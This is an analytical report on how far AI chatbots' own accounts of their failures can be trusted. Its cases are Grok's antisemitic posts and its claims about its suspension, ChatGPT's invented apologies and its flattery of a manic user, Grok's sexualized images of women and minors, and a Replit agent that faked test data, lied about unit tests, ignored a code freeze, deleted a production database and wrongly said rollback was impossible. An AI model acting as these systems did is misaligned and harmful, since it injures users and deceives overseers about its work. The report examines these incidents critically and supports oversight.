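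Most of the revived instructions were mundane. Grok was to reply in the language of the post, leave out links, and not promise to do things for users. It was also to be "extremely skeptical" and not defer blindly to mainstream authority. xAI had published the same words in May as part of Grok's approved prompt, so at least some of the old text had once been official policy.

To find the cause, xAI ran what it called ablations, in which engineers remove parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. It blamed three lines of Grok's instructions. Under the first, Grok was to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Under the second, it was to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. Under the third, it was to answer "just like a human", be engaging, and not repeat information already in the post. According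 to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech.

xAI deleted the old instructions and reran the posts and threads that had set Grok off, to check that the problem was gone. It also said that it had rebuilt the system, added monitoring and pre-release checks, and would publish the new prompt on GitHub. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that the replacement told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias both in the media and on X.

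Grok soon repeated the company's explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a reply Grok posted once it was back on X, telling a user who complained about the fix that "deprecated code" had turned it into "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". This was closer to xAI's findings than anything Grok had said on the day, but Grok posted it after xAI had published those findings and used the same terms, so the reply doesn't independently support them.

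### How a few lines could produce the posts

Grok's replies on X have to fit both its instructions and the thread it is answering. If the instructions tell it to reflect the tone of the post, it takes on the tone of a racist thread, and its reply gives the next one more racist material to match. The rule against repeating what a post already contains could make this worse. If a thread only hints at something about Jewish surnames, the obvious thing left to add is the accusation itself. xAI did not spell out this effect of the rule, but it fits the exchanges people recorded.

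Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told CNN that a language model has to have trained on conspiracy theories to talk about them, and suggested forums like 4chan as a possible source. Grok also mentioned 4chan when CNN asked about its replies on July 8, but it described the forum as a source it looked to, whereas Riedl was talking about training data. Riedl thought that permission to be politically incorrect had opened up parts of the network that normally go unused. He said extra words in a prompt often have very little effect on a model, but sometimes "push it over a tipping point".

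Mowshowitz doubted that the July 6 line could have done this alone, and was confident that adding it to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had a similar effect. He suspected that xAI had also been fine-tuning the model. He quoted another observer, Wyatt Walls, who noticed a larger prompt change two days earlier, which removed warnings to be careful with X posts and web results. Mowshowitz also said that a model can spiral because, once it has written something extreme, it predicts what an author of such things would write next.

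He wrote before xAI disclosed the revived instructions, so he was judging only part of the prompt. His doubt still has some force, because the three lines xAI blamed are also fairly mild. The private Grok behaved well, which supports xAI's explanation because it suggests that something specific to the X bot caused the problem. But even if xAI is right that the model had not changed, its training may have mattered a great deal, since a different model might have stayed polite when given the same three lines.

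### What xAI left unexplained

CNN found that on July 6, before the update, Grok was already offering users "red-pill truths" about Hollywood, including "historical Jewish overrepresentation in studios". The instructions that came back late on July 7 cannot have caused that. The line about politically incorrect claims might have, because xAI added it on July 6, but CNN does not give the time of Grok's reply.

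xAI removed that line on July 8, in the middle of the crisis, and then left it out of its explanation. It may have tested the line and found it harmless. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that Grok 4's prompt contained a similar permission, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it there after a further round of edits. A company that believed this line had made its chatbot praise Hitler would presumably not have kept it in the next model. But xAI published no results from its ablations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it tested the line at all, or how much each of the three others contributed.

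The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had led Grok astray. He wrote on the social network Bluesky that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok started the antisemitism itself, in a thread with no earlier bigotry, and continued despite pushback from several users. TechCrunch quotes him calling the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified". Musk's version cannot fully explain this example, because Grok was not responding to a bigoted user. The example is less damaging to xAI's explanation, because although an instruction to match the thread's tone cannot account for it, instructions to be engaging and unafraid of giving offense could.

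xAI did not say who made the update or why the retired instructions were still in the code. It described its testing procedures at length without saying whether this change had gone through them. It also gave "increased abusive usage" as its reason for switching the bot off, which shifts some of the blame back to users, as Musk had done.

Grok had told Stancil that someone had loosened its restraints, and xAI confirmed that Grok's instructions had changed in that direction. But Grok said Musk had done this deliberately, while xAI said the part of the change it acknowledged was accidental. In its recorded answers from July 8, Grok never mentioned an instruction to match the tone of a thread, although xAI said that instruction was in place all day and singled it out.

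### The suspension on August 11

On Monday, August 11, 2025, Grok's page on X showed a notice that the account was suspended. The notice gave no specific reason, only X's standard statement that it suspends accounts that violate its rules. The account was back within half an hour. Rolling Stone put the suspension at roughly 15 minutes, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok claims it was suspended from X* (Herbert, 2025).

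Users asked Grok what had happened, and its answers varied by user and by language. The Daily Beast's *X Suspends Elon's Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again* prints some of the answers with the questions users asked. NDTV (2025) reproduces several of the posts, and Rizwan (2025), in *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?*, adds replies in French and Portuguese. Reporters also put the question to Grok for AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* and The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025).

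| Who asked, or what they asked | Grok's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Was it true that X had suspended it? | "No, it's not true"; the rumor was probably misinformation | Contradicted |
| Users sharing a screenshot of the notice | The screenshot was "fake" and came from a July glitch | Contradicted |
| Why had X taken it down? | "Inappropriate posts", which xAI had since removed | Unverified |
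| Several users | It had said that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza | Unverified |
| A user, in English | Replies "seen as antisemitic" | Unverified |
| A user, in French | It had quoted homicide statistics by race, and people mass-reported it | Unverified |
| A user, in Portuguese | Perhaps "bugs or mass reports" | Unverified |
| A user | "Identifying an individual in adult content" | Unverified |
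| AFP | A July update loosened its filters, and its blunt replies on Gaza triggered hate-speech flags | Unverified |
| The Hill | The reason "remains unclear", with no official statement | Confirmed |

Grok repeatedly gave the Gaza explanation, citing the International Court of Justice, UN experts, Amnesty International and the Israeli rights group B'Tselem. Gizmodo (2025) could not verify the screenshots of one version, but NDTV reproduces a post from Grok's account that gives much the same reason, so Grok did make the claim. The repetition is poor evidence that the claim was true, because Grok could find any reply it had already posted on X when it wrote a new one.

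Its answer to The Hill suggests that this happened. Grok said the reason was unclear, then reported that "Grok itself claimed in now-deleted posts" that its comments on Gaza were the cause, citing its own earlier replies as a source in the third person. xAI had run into a similar problem in July. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the company explained that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it searched for what Musk or xAI might have said. xAI then told the model to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". That instruction was about beliefs, so it may not have stopped Grok from relying on old posts for facts about itself.

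Other answers appear to draw on the events of July. On July 8, xAI's staff had announced that they were removing "the inappropriate posts" and taking action against hate speech. On August 11, Grok blamed its suspension on "inappropriate posts" and said that xAI had removed them and added safeguards against hate speech. The replies about a fake screenshot and about antisemitism both explicitly mention the July incident.

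The timing better supports the adult-content explanation. Herbert cites Rolling Stone's finding that Grok's last reply before the suspension was to a user who asked for the name of a woman in a pornographic video. However, the request doesn't prove that Grok supplied a name, and X may have acted on an earlier post. Grok also said that X had lifted the suspension "after refinements". Herbert saw no sign of any, because Grok went on calling the Gaza campaign a genocide and answering requests to name performers in porn videos.

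Grok told AFP that "Musk and xAI are censoring me" and that they were "constantly fiddling" with its settings. The public prompt history for July shows that xAI did edit Grok's instructions often. Grok also said the motive was to avoid controversies that might drive away advertisers or break X's rules, but nothing on record confirms that.

### What Musk and X disclosed

Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok did not really know why it had been suspended. In another post he joked, "Man, we sure shoot ourselves in the foot a lot!" xAI referred The Daily Beast to the "dumb error" post when asked for comment. X did not immediately answer AFP, The Hill or Gizmodo. NDTV reported, without quoting him, that Musk blamed internal misunderstandings at X and xAI. He did not say who or what had made the error, and neither company is known to have published a full explanation.

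Musk's remark contradicts Grok's claims that there had been no suspension, but it reveals little about the cause. X's software might have wrongly flagged a post about Gaza, or a wave of user reports might have triggered an automatic limit. Either would be a dumb error and would make one of Grok's explanations roughly correct. Grok's reply in Portuguese about bugs is closest to what Musk said, though Grok offered that explanation only as a possibility.

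Grok was much less able to explain its suspension than its July posts. The posts were public, so a search result or a user's screenshot could have corrected Grok's denial, and anyone else could check it. A person or software at X decided on the suspension, and Grok could not observe that decision. Unless someone at X put the reason into Grok's prompt or posted it publicly, Grok had no more information than the people questioning it. Grok told The Hill that the reason was unclear, which was the only answer it had evidence for.

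Some coverage treated Grok's guesses as admissions. The Daily Beast opened its story by saying Grok had "admitted" to crossing into hate speech again, and put the offense in its headline. Further down, the article quotes Grok telling another user that X had never suspended it.

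## Apologies written on request by ChatGPT and Grok

Many chatbot apologies in the news were written because a user asked for one. Users demand them from coding agents too, as a Replit customer did in July 2025. When a person apologizes, listeners assume they remember the act and intend to behave differently. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, tested whether those assumptions hold for ChatGPT by asking it to apologize for things it had never done.

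### The giraffe and the radishes

In a new conversation with no chat history, Shane brought up a supposed discussion from a month earlier in which ChatGPT had urged the board to hire a very tall giraffe with great hair as chief executive. According to Shane, the giraffe had since made no decisions and spent his days eating the trees in the courtyard, and the board wanted an explanation and a formal apology.

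ChatGPT apologized that its recommendation had relied "too heavily on superficial traits" and not enough on "executive competency, decision-making aptitude, or opposable thumbs". Nearly everything in this answer came from Shane's request. She had mentioned height and hair, which ChatGPT called superficial traits, and had said that the giraffe decided nothing, which ChatGPT turned into an apology for overlooking his decision-making. ChatGPT itself added the reason for the recommendation, which it had never made.

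It also apologized for advising Shane to trade a cow for three beans, and for letting cloned dinosaurs loose in Central Park. It said a fleet of robotic ducks was already on the way to lead the dinosaurs out.

ChatGPT may have recognized these as jokes and played along, so Shane also tried a believable case and complained that it had recommended planting radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it said it had used generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future. A gardener could not tell from that answer that the mistake was invented. ChatGPT also could not keep its promise, because the next conversation about radishes would start with no record of this one.

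Lowering the Bar's *ChatGPT Confesses to a Crime It Didn’t Commit* describes a test in which Paul Heaton of Penn's law school accused ChatGPT of hacking. ChatGPT denied everything at first and confessed only after Heaton used police interrogation tactics, such as telling it that things would go better if it admitted what it did.

Shane's test shows that a chatbot's apology is no evidence that the incident happened, and that the reasons in it may be fiction. Shane goes further than the test supports, concluding that any apology or self-reflection from a chatbot is meaningless. Shane deliberately gave ChatGPT no record to work from, and its answer might be more informative when the context window contains the conversation that went wrong.

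### "Please self-report what went wrong"

Jacob Irwin, an IT worker in Wisconsin who is on the autism spectrum, began discussing a faster-than-light spaceship drive with ChatGPT in March 2025. By May it was telling him his theory was sound. The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) quotes the chats. Irwin wrote that his mother thought he was acting crazy, and ChatGPT replied, "She thought you were spiraling. You were ascending." When Irwin, who was barely sleeping or eating, asked whether he was unwell, ChatGPT answered, "Not by any clinical standard." On May 26 his mother, Dawn Gajdosik, took him to an emergency room, where doctors diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

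Gajdosik later went through the chat log, which ran to hundreds of pages, and typed "please self-report what went wrong". ChatGPT answered that it had "failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic or dissociative episode". It said it had given "the illusion of sentient companionship" and blurred the line between role-play and reality. It also said it should have regularly reminded Irwin that it was a language model without beliefs or feelings, and that it had not upheld its "higher duty to stabilize, protect and gently guide" him.

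Gajdosik's request assumed that ChatGPT was at fault, so it was unlikely to answer that it had done nothing wrong. But according to The Wall Street Journal, she had said nothing about her son's condition. Her five words did not mention mania, role-play or companionship, whereas Shane's request contained the whole giraffe story. ChatGPT must have got those details from somewhere else, most likely the chats, where Irwin had asked whether he was crazy and had passed on his mother's worries. The answer also addressed Irwin as "you", so Gajdosik was probably using his account. How much of the log ChatGPT had access to is less clear, since hundreds of pages may not have fit in its context window.

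The chats support the self-report's main points, but the lines the newspaper quotes from it are, if anything, too mild. ChatGPT had told Irwin outright that he was not delusional, whereas "failed to interrupt" suggests that it merely did nothing while he became ill.

### Causes ChatGPT could not see

The only cause ChatGPT gave in the quoted lines was that it had matched Irwin's tone and intensity. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had already explained why ChatGPT flattered people, though the explanation was not about Irwin. The postmortem covers an update to GPT-4o, the model Irwin was using. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25.

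OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt that the new model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so the company released it. It began rolling back the update three days later.

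ChatGPT could not have read any of this in Irwin's chats. But the April update doesn't fully explain the chats either, because the worst exchanges came in May, after the rollback. There were also signs of trouble in March, before the update, when OpenAI's leaders were getting puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT was shedding light on mysteries of the universe, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

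On August 4, 2025, OpenAI conceded in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that GPT-4o had in some instances fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". This closely matches what ChatGPT had told Gajdosik. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. This possible explanation fits Irwin's case better than the April update does, because he sent 1,460 messages in two days in late May, by his lawyers' count. OpenAI has not published any test on his chats that would establish the cause.

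### The self-report in the lawsuit

Irwin sued OpenAI in November 2025. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), his lawyers write that ChatGPT "admitted to multiple critical failures" when Gajdosik asked it to assess itself. They list six failures and attach what they call a copy of its answer.

The attached document is apparently a different self-report. It is dated July 27, a week after the newspaper story, and contains none of the lines the newspaper quoted. It lists eight failures, worded differently from the lawyers' six. According to the document, Irwin requested part of it, a letter to his therapist.

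The July 27 document reads as if it were written for a dispute. ChatGPT calls it "a full and unfiltered admission of responsibility" and adds a supplement titled "AI Safety Logs". By then Gajdosik had asked OpenAI to help pay for her son's recovery. The exhibit doesn't include the prompt, so readers can't tell how much of this tone the user asked for.

The self-report is also a poor summary of the May chats. The Tech Justice Law Project complaint is largely about faster-than-light travel, but in the self-report ChatGPT never mentions it and apologizes instead for encouraging "superpowers", "mantras" and "stats". Irwin had gone back to ChatGPT on July 26, so it may have been drawing mostly on that weekend's conversation, with a few details from the earlier story. The supplement dates both ChatGPT's failure and the start of Irwin's mental health crisis to between June 10 and 18. By the lawyers'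 own timeline, the crisis began in May, Irwin was in a psychiatric facility until June 12, and he was not using ChatGPT during those weeks.

| Self-report | ChatGPT's statement | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | It did not interrupt signs of mania | The chats reassure Irwin that he is well; doctors diagnosed mania | Confirmed |
| Before July 20 | It gave an illusion of sentient companionship | In one chat it tells Irwin "you gave me a purpose" | Confirmed |
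| Before July 20 | It had a "higher duty" to protect him | OpenAI's published rules discouraged flattery; nobody has produced a rule in these terms | Unverified |
| July 27 | OpenAI's "internal publications" acknowledge the risks | OpenAI acknowledged similar risks in public; no internal paper has come out | Unverified |
| July 27 | ChatGPT has no "timeout" for users returning from a mental health break | OpenAI added reminders to take breaks on August 4 | Lack of break reminders confirmed; the rest unverified |
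| July 27 | It failed Irwin on June 10–18 | His lawyers say he was away from ChatGPT | Contradicted |

ChatGPT was roughly right about the missing timeout. It had no access to OpenAI's product plans, but it could have inferred that there was no timeout from the chats, since nothing in them had interrupted Irwin. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report something the chats would not have shown: OpenAI's safety researchers had suggested nudging people to take breaks months before the company did it.

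ChatGPT ended the first part of its July 27 self-report with "I will not do it again." It had already taken the blame once, in its answer to Gajdosik, but that apology evidently made no difference. On July 26 it greeted Irwin as "you glorious maniac" and assured him that "we absolutely did it", drawing on saved memories, the notes ChatGPT keeps about a user for later conversations. OpenAI can change how ChatGPT behaves. Steakin (2025) reports in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* that in October the company announced an update that it said cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

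The complaint gives only one side's account. OpenAI told Steakin that it was reviewing the filings and that it trains ChatGPT to recognize signs of distress and guide people toward real-world support. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a California court grouped twelve suits against the company, including Irwin's, in February 2026. That order did not decide whether the lawyers' version of the chats is correct.

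### Grok's apology and its opposite

In late December 2025, users on X were replying to photos of women and asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. It also complied when one user asked it to put two young girls in "sexy underwear", as Parker Molloy recounts in The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*.

On December 31, after a user told it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", Grok posted a message that began "Dear Community" and expressed deep regret for generating the image of the girls three days earlier. "It was a failure in safeguards," it wrote, adding that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". Many outlets reported that Grok had apologized. Newsweek put the apology in its headline, and Reuters used "Grok says" but later changed the wording. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*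 (2026) points out that most of the coverage omitted the user's request.

Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology". Grok again addressed the community, writing, "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off." It signed the message "Unapologetically, Grok". The two statements appeared within 24 hours of each other, according to *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*. Other users had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, the Star Wars character.

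| What the user wanted | Grok's answer | Verdict on its claims |
|---|---|---|
| A heartfelt apology that explains what happened | It regrets the image; safeguards failed; xAI is reviewing | Image confirmed; safeguard failure and review unverified |
| A defiant non-apology | It made an image, "big deal" | Image confirmed |
| To know whether it had made such images of minors | There were "isolated cases"; improvements are under way | Images confirmed; "isolated" and improvements unverified |
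| Action, after days of flagging the problem | "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" | Unverified |

Grok acknowledged making the image in both "Dear Community" messages, probably because it had access to the image or posts about it. Whether it apologized depended on the user's wording. Ars Technica quotes an exchange in which the humorist who posts as dril asked Grok to take the apology back and call its critics "the real pedophiles". Grok refused, replying, "No can do—my apology stands." It gave the insult in dril's request as its reason, so it might have withdrawn the apology if asked more politely.

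### What xAI did about the images

Grok's most newsworthy claims were about xAI. Grok wrote "We've identified lapses" in answer to a user, as Futurism reported. The line sounds like a company statement, and xAI staff had posted as "we" from the same account the previous July. xAI said nothing for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026), and Reuters's request for comment got the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies."

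The following Tuesday, January 6, WIRED reporters counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in Grok's public output in under five minutes. Techdirt took this as a sign that nothing had changed. The count is good evidence that xAI had not fixed Grok's image generation in general. However, Grok had promised to fix the generation of child sexual abuse material, and the count doesn't show whether xAI had done anything about images of children.

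Grok also referred to "isolated cases" in an answer quoted by The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. The answer began "I've reviewed recent interactions", but gave no number and did not explain how Grok had reviewed them. At the peak in January, people were using Grok to undress others in images thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Nobody has published a reliable count of how many of those images showed minors. At least one more did. Samantha Smith, a survivor of childhood sexual abuse, tested Grok with a photo from her First Communion and found that it would alter that too.

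"A failure in safeguards" is also doubtful as a description of the whole episode. Altering images of minors broke xAI's acceptable use policy, as the Arizona Daily Star noted, but the company had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexually suggestive material the previous summer. The Present Age argues that xAI deliberately built Grok to be less restricted than its competitors. If so, many of the images of adults resulted from a product decision, which Grok's apology did not mention.

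*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X eventually blocked worldwide any edits showing real people in revealing clothing, and blocked newly generated images of that kind in places where they are illegal. By then, a German minister had accused Grok of breaking the EU's Digital Services Act, and a Brazilian legislator had called for its suspension. The restrictions show that X could limit what Grok produced, but they are not evidence that xAI was already reviewing anything on December 31, when a user asked Grok for a heartfelt note and it wrote that a review was under way.

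### Whether a chatbot can "admit" something

Molloy had criticized this kind of coverage six months earlier, after The Wall Street Journal sent subscribers a notification about ChatGPT's "stunning moment of self reflection". In *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, published in The Present Age, Molloy objects to the word "admitted", arguing that ChatGPT responded to a prompt asking what went wrong with text that resembled an analysis of wrongdoing, and that this was not reflection. Molloy also argues that the word makes the product look responsible instead of the company, and points out that when a car's brakes fail, no headline announces that a Toyota Camry has apologized for the crash.

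Molloy's point about responsibility holds even when a chatbot's account is accurate. ChatGPT cannot commit OpenAI to anything, and Gajdosik learned nothing from its apology about why the company had released the model or what it would change. News outlets also make the opposite mistake of attributing a company's apology to its chatbot. Molloy cites an NBC headline from July 2025 that credited Grok with xAI's apology for Grok's antisemitic posts.

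The argument about text generation is weaker, because a model also generates text when it summarizes a contract correctly. How it produces an answer doesn't determine whether the answer is true. Gajdosik had hundreds of pages to read, and ChatGPT correctly pointed out problems in them, including the role-play and the missing reality checks. That is useful to a worried parent if she treats it as a guide to the log and ignores the claims about duties and safeguards. Gajdosik could have made the answer easier to check by asking for the exact messages where ChatGPT went wrong, with their dates. The form that reduced false claims in tests by Zhu and colleagues also had a field for evidence.

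The Wall Street Journal's headline drew attention to ChatGPT's self-report, but the newspaper also reviewed all of Irwin's chats from May 1 onward, interviewed him and his mother, and put questions to OpenAI. The messages it found, such as one telling Irwin during a manic episode that he was not delusional, would have supported the story without any confession from ChatGPT.

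## The Replit agent on the deleted production database, July 2025

Replit runs a website where people describe software in ordinary English and an agent writes and runs the code. Enthusiasts call this vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who said he was not a coder, spent about a hundred hours building an app this way and posted about it on X almost every day. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies, and wanted the app to match founders with executives from SaaStr's contacts. According to The Stack, the agent ran on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

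After the agent deleted the app's production database, Lemkin questioned it at length. The agent had better evidence than Grok usually had. It could quote Lemkin's earlier instructions, so at least part of the record was still in its context window.

### From the first prototype to the empty database

*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) reconstructs the sessions from Lemkin's posts. Lemkin started on July 10 and had a prototype within hours. By July 12 he was spending about 80% of his time testing it.

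On July 13 the app stopped working, and Lemkin kept fixing the same faults. The agent had added invented people to the database and overwritten it without asking. The agent also built a fake parallel algorithm that made the app look functional, according to Gil in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. More made-up data turned up on July 14. The next day Lemkin began isolating each day's changes to protect the parts that worked.

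On July 16 the agent admitted that it had reported test results from values written into the code, when the test was supposed to use real data. It called itself "lazy and deceptive".

According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), on July 17 Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood and calculated that he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. But in a post that TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates to the same day, he complained that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day". He said it was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and lying about a unit test, a small program that checks one part of the software. He had the agent write an apology email, then said the email also contained lies or half-truths.

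On Friday, July 18, Lemkin found the database empty. He wrote that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted it since his last session, so he apparently had not watched it happen. Press reports count that Friday as day 8 or day 9 of the project, depending on where they start.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on changing the code until someone lifts it. Companies usually enforce a freeze with permissions. Lemkin typed his into the chat as an instruction, and Replit had no setting that could enforce it. SaaStr says he repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

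### What the agent said under questioning

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said yes, and that it had wiped live records on 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies despite a directive to make no more changes without explicit permission. When Lemkin pressed it for a reason, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking". According to NDTV, the agent said this happened when its database queries came back empty. Lemkin also asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, and it answered 95.

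The user's question already included the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, so the agent could have agreed with all three without checking anything. The record counts and the empty queries were not in the question and more likely came from the transcript. But the agent had been inventing data for days, so a precise number from it was weak evidence by itself.

| The agent's statement | Later evidence | Verdict |
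|---|---|---|
| It deleted the production database | Replit's chief executive said the same | Confirmed |
| The database held 1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies | SaaStr repeats the figures; Replit gave no count | Unverified outside SaaStr |
| It acted without permission during a freeze | The agent quoted Lemkin's instruction; Replit acknowledged the freeze problem | Confirmed |
| Its queries had come back empty | Nobody has published the log | Unverified |
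| It "panicked instead of thinking" | Nobody has published its chain of thought | Unverified |
| It destroyed "months of work" | Lemkin had started the app eight days earlier, and the data came back | Contradicted |
| The damage was 95 out of 100 | The scale had no definition | Unverified |
| Rollback was impossible, because it had destroyed every version | Lemkin restored the database the next day | Contradicted |

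Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion on July 20. He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never have been possible. His confirmation is good evidence because Replit had access to its own systems and the admission embarrassed a company that advertised itself as the safest place for vibe coding. Lemkin's screenshots are good evidence of what the agent said. But he never posted his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack points out. Those gaps matter most when trying to explain why the agent deleted the data.

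The empty query results are a plausible trigger for the command the agent confessed to running, but it's unclear why they were empty. A query can return nothing because it looks in the wrong table, the connection has failed, or the data is already gone. In the last case, something earlier had emptied the database, and the command destroyed little. The agent had overwritten the same database without asking five days earlier. By Masad's account, the agent was responsible either way, but he didn't identify which command did the damage or what the agent had just read.

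The agent's statement that it "panicked instead of thinking" is partly checkable. Replit's records might show whether the model wrote any reasoning before it ran the command. Resampling from that point, with the empty result in some runs and a normal one in others, could show whether the empty result triggered the deletion, but not whether anything like panic took place. People who wreck a database often say they panicked, and a model trained on their accounts could use the word without being in any such state.

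The agent's line about "months of work" is a smaller error. The app was just over a week old, and Lemkin had been posting about his progress daily. The agent was describing the scale of a typical disaster rather than this one, although the contact records may have taken SaaStr longer to collect than the app took to build.

Lemkin's retelling of the confession also changed. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, he quotes what he calls the exact message, which begins with "JFC". None of the 2025 reports attributes that expression to the agent, but Lemkin used it himself in his July 19 post. The later version gets the wording wrong, but its explanation, that the agent deleted everything because the database appeared empty, agrees in substance with the screenshots.

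### The rollback that worked

The agent's most harmful statement was that a rollback could not restore the database. Lemkin wrote on July 19 that the agent had assured him that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, and that a rollback was impossible in this case because the agent had wiped out every saved version. In the same post he reported that this was wrong and that "the rollback did work".

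Sources agree that the data was recovered but disagree about who recovered it. Fortune says Lemkin recovered it manually. SFist (2025) says Replit confirmed a restoration from backup and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination". Fast Company's interview with Masad, quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, says Replit was able to recover the data. These accounts may be compatible, since Lemkin could have restored the data himself from a backup that Replit kept. Masad also said he had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning to offer help, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

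Some reference works misreport the data loss. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), records "permanent data loss". The AI Incident Database is more accurate, noting that the agent wrongly called rollback impossible and that this delayed recovery, but it also reports significant data loss.

Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim that it had deleted the database and discovered that the claim was wrong. Taken literally, this would mean the deletion never happened, which contradicts Masad. Lemkin probably meant that the data was not permanently lost.

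The Stack has little sympathy for him. Replit's quick-start guide already said that a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and undoes "any database changes" made since, so anyone who had read it would have known to try one. That criticism is partly fair, but the agent had also claimed that it had destroyed every version. No manual could have refuted that claim, and a beginner who believed it had no reason to try a rollback.

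This second claim was also a false confession, because the agent reported more damage than it had done. The claim most likely came from the conversation itself. Lemkin was furious, the agent had already agreed that it had caused a catastrophe, and a total, irreversible loss was consistent with what it had said so far.

A simpler explanation for the first claim is that, in most programming tools, reverting the code leaves the database unchanged, so a model with no specific information about Replit would tend to give that answer. The claim is more accurate today. According to Replit's 2026 documentation, rollbacks do not change the database unless the user asks, and restoring a production database takes a separate procedure.

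### Two conditions the agent left out

In the answers that Lemkin and the press reported, the agent blamed its own judgment. Later information indicated that much of the cause was how Replit had set things up.

Replit had given the app a single database for both development and live use. Developers normally keep two, so that a mistake made while testing can ruin only a copy. According to the opening of Replit's later announcement, carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur, its apps had until then used one database for both purposes. SaaStr says Lemkin had never imagined that the two were the same. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that a single database made changes simpler. But it also meant that every experiment by the agent ran on the live data.

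A Replit spokesperson conceded less, saying in a report archived by the AI Incident Database that keeping the development and production databases separate "has always been possible" and that the company would now take a more active role in it. Both statements can be true if users could set up a second database themselves. Lemkin could not code, so he was among the customers least likely to do so.

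The shared database may also explain why the rollback worked so easily. The quick-start guide described rollback as acting on the development environment. Because the development and live versions of the app shared one database, rolling back development also rolled back the live data.

The other condition concerned documentation. Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget, and that a fix was on its way. The fix appears in Replit's product update *August 1, 2025* (2025), which announces that the agent now has direct access to Replit's documentation and can answer questions about the platform's features. The update, which doesn't mention Lemkin, also includes a database screen redesigned to make it easier to tell development from production.

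The agent might have been able to discover that the database was shared, because its connection settings were probably within its reach. It is harder to see how it could have reported the missing documentation, since nothing in the transcript would show that a manual was missing, and the agent had no way of telling that its general knowledge about rollbacks did not apply. When Lemkin asked why things had gone wrong, the agent answered by describing its own character, which was the part of the explanation he could do least about.

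Masad also promised better backups and a planning mode in which the agent could talk but not change anything, which Replit later released as Plan Mode. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they amounted to a true code freeze, because the agent can edit again once the user leaves planning mode. Lemkin had already posted on July 20 that there was no way to enforce a freeze in apps like Replit. He said that seconds after that post, the agent broke the freeze he had just declared.

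Separating the databases limits what an agent can destroy, even if its behaviour does not improve. Backups need the same protection. In April 2026, a Cursor agent erased both the production database and the backups of the company PocketOS, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

### The postmortem that Replit promised

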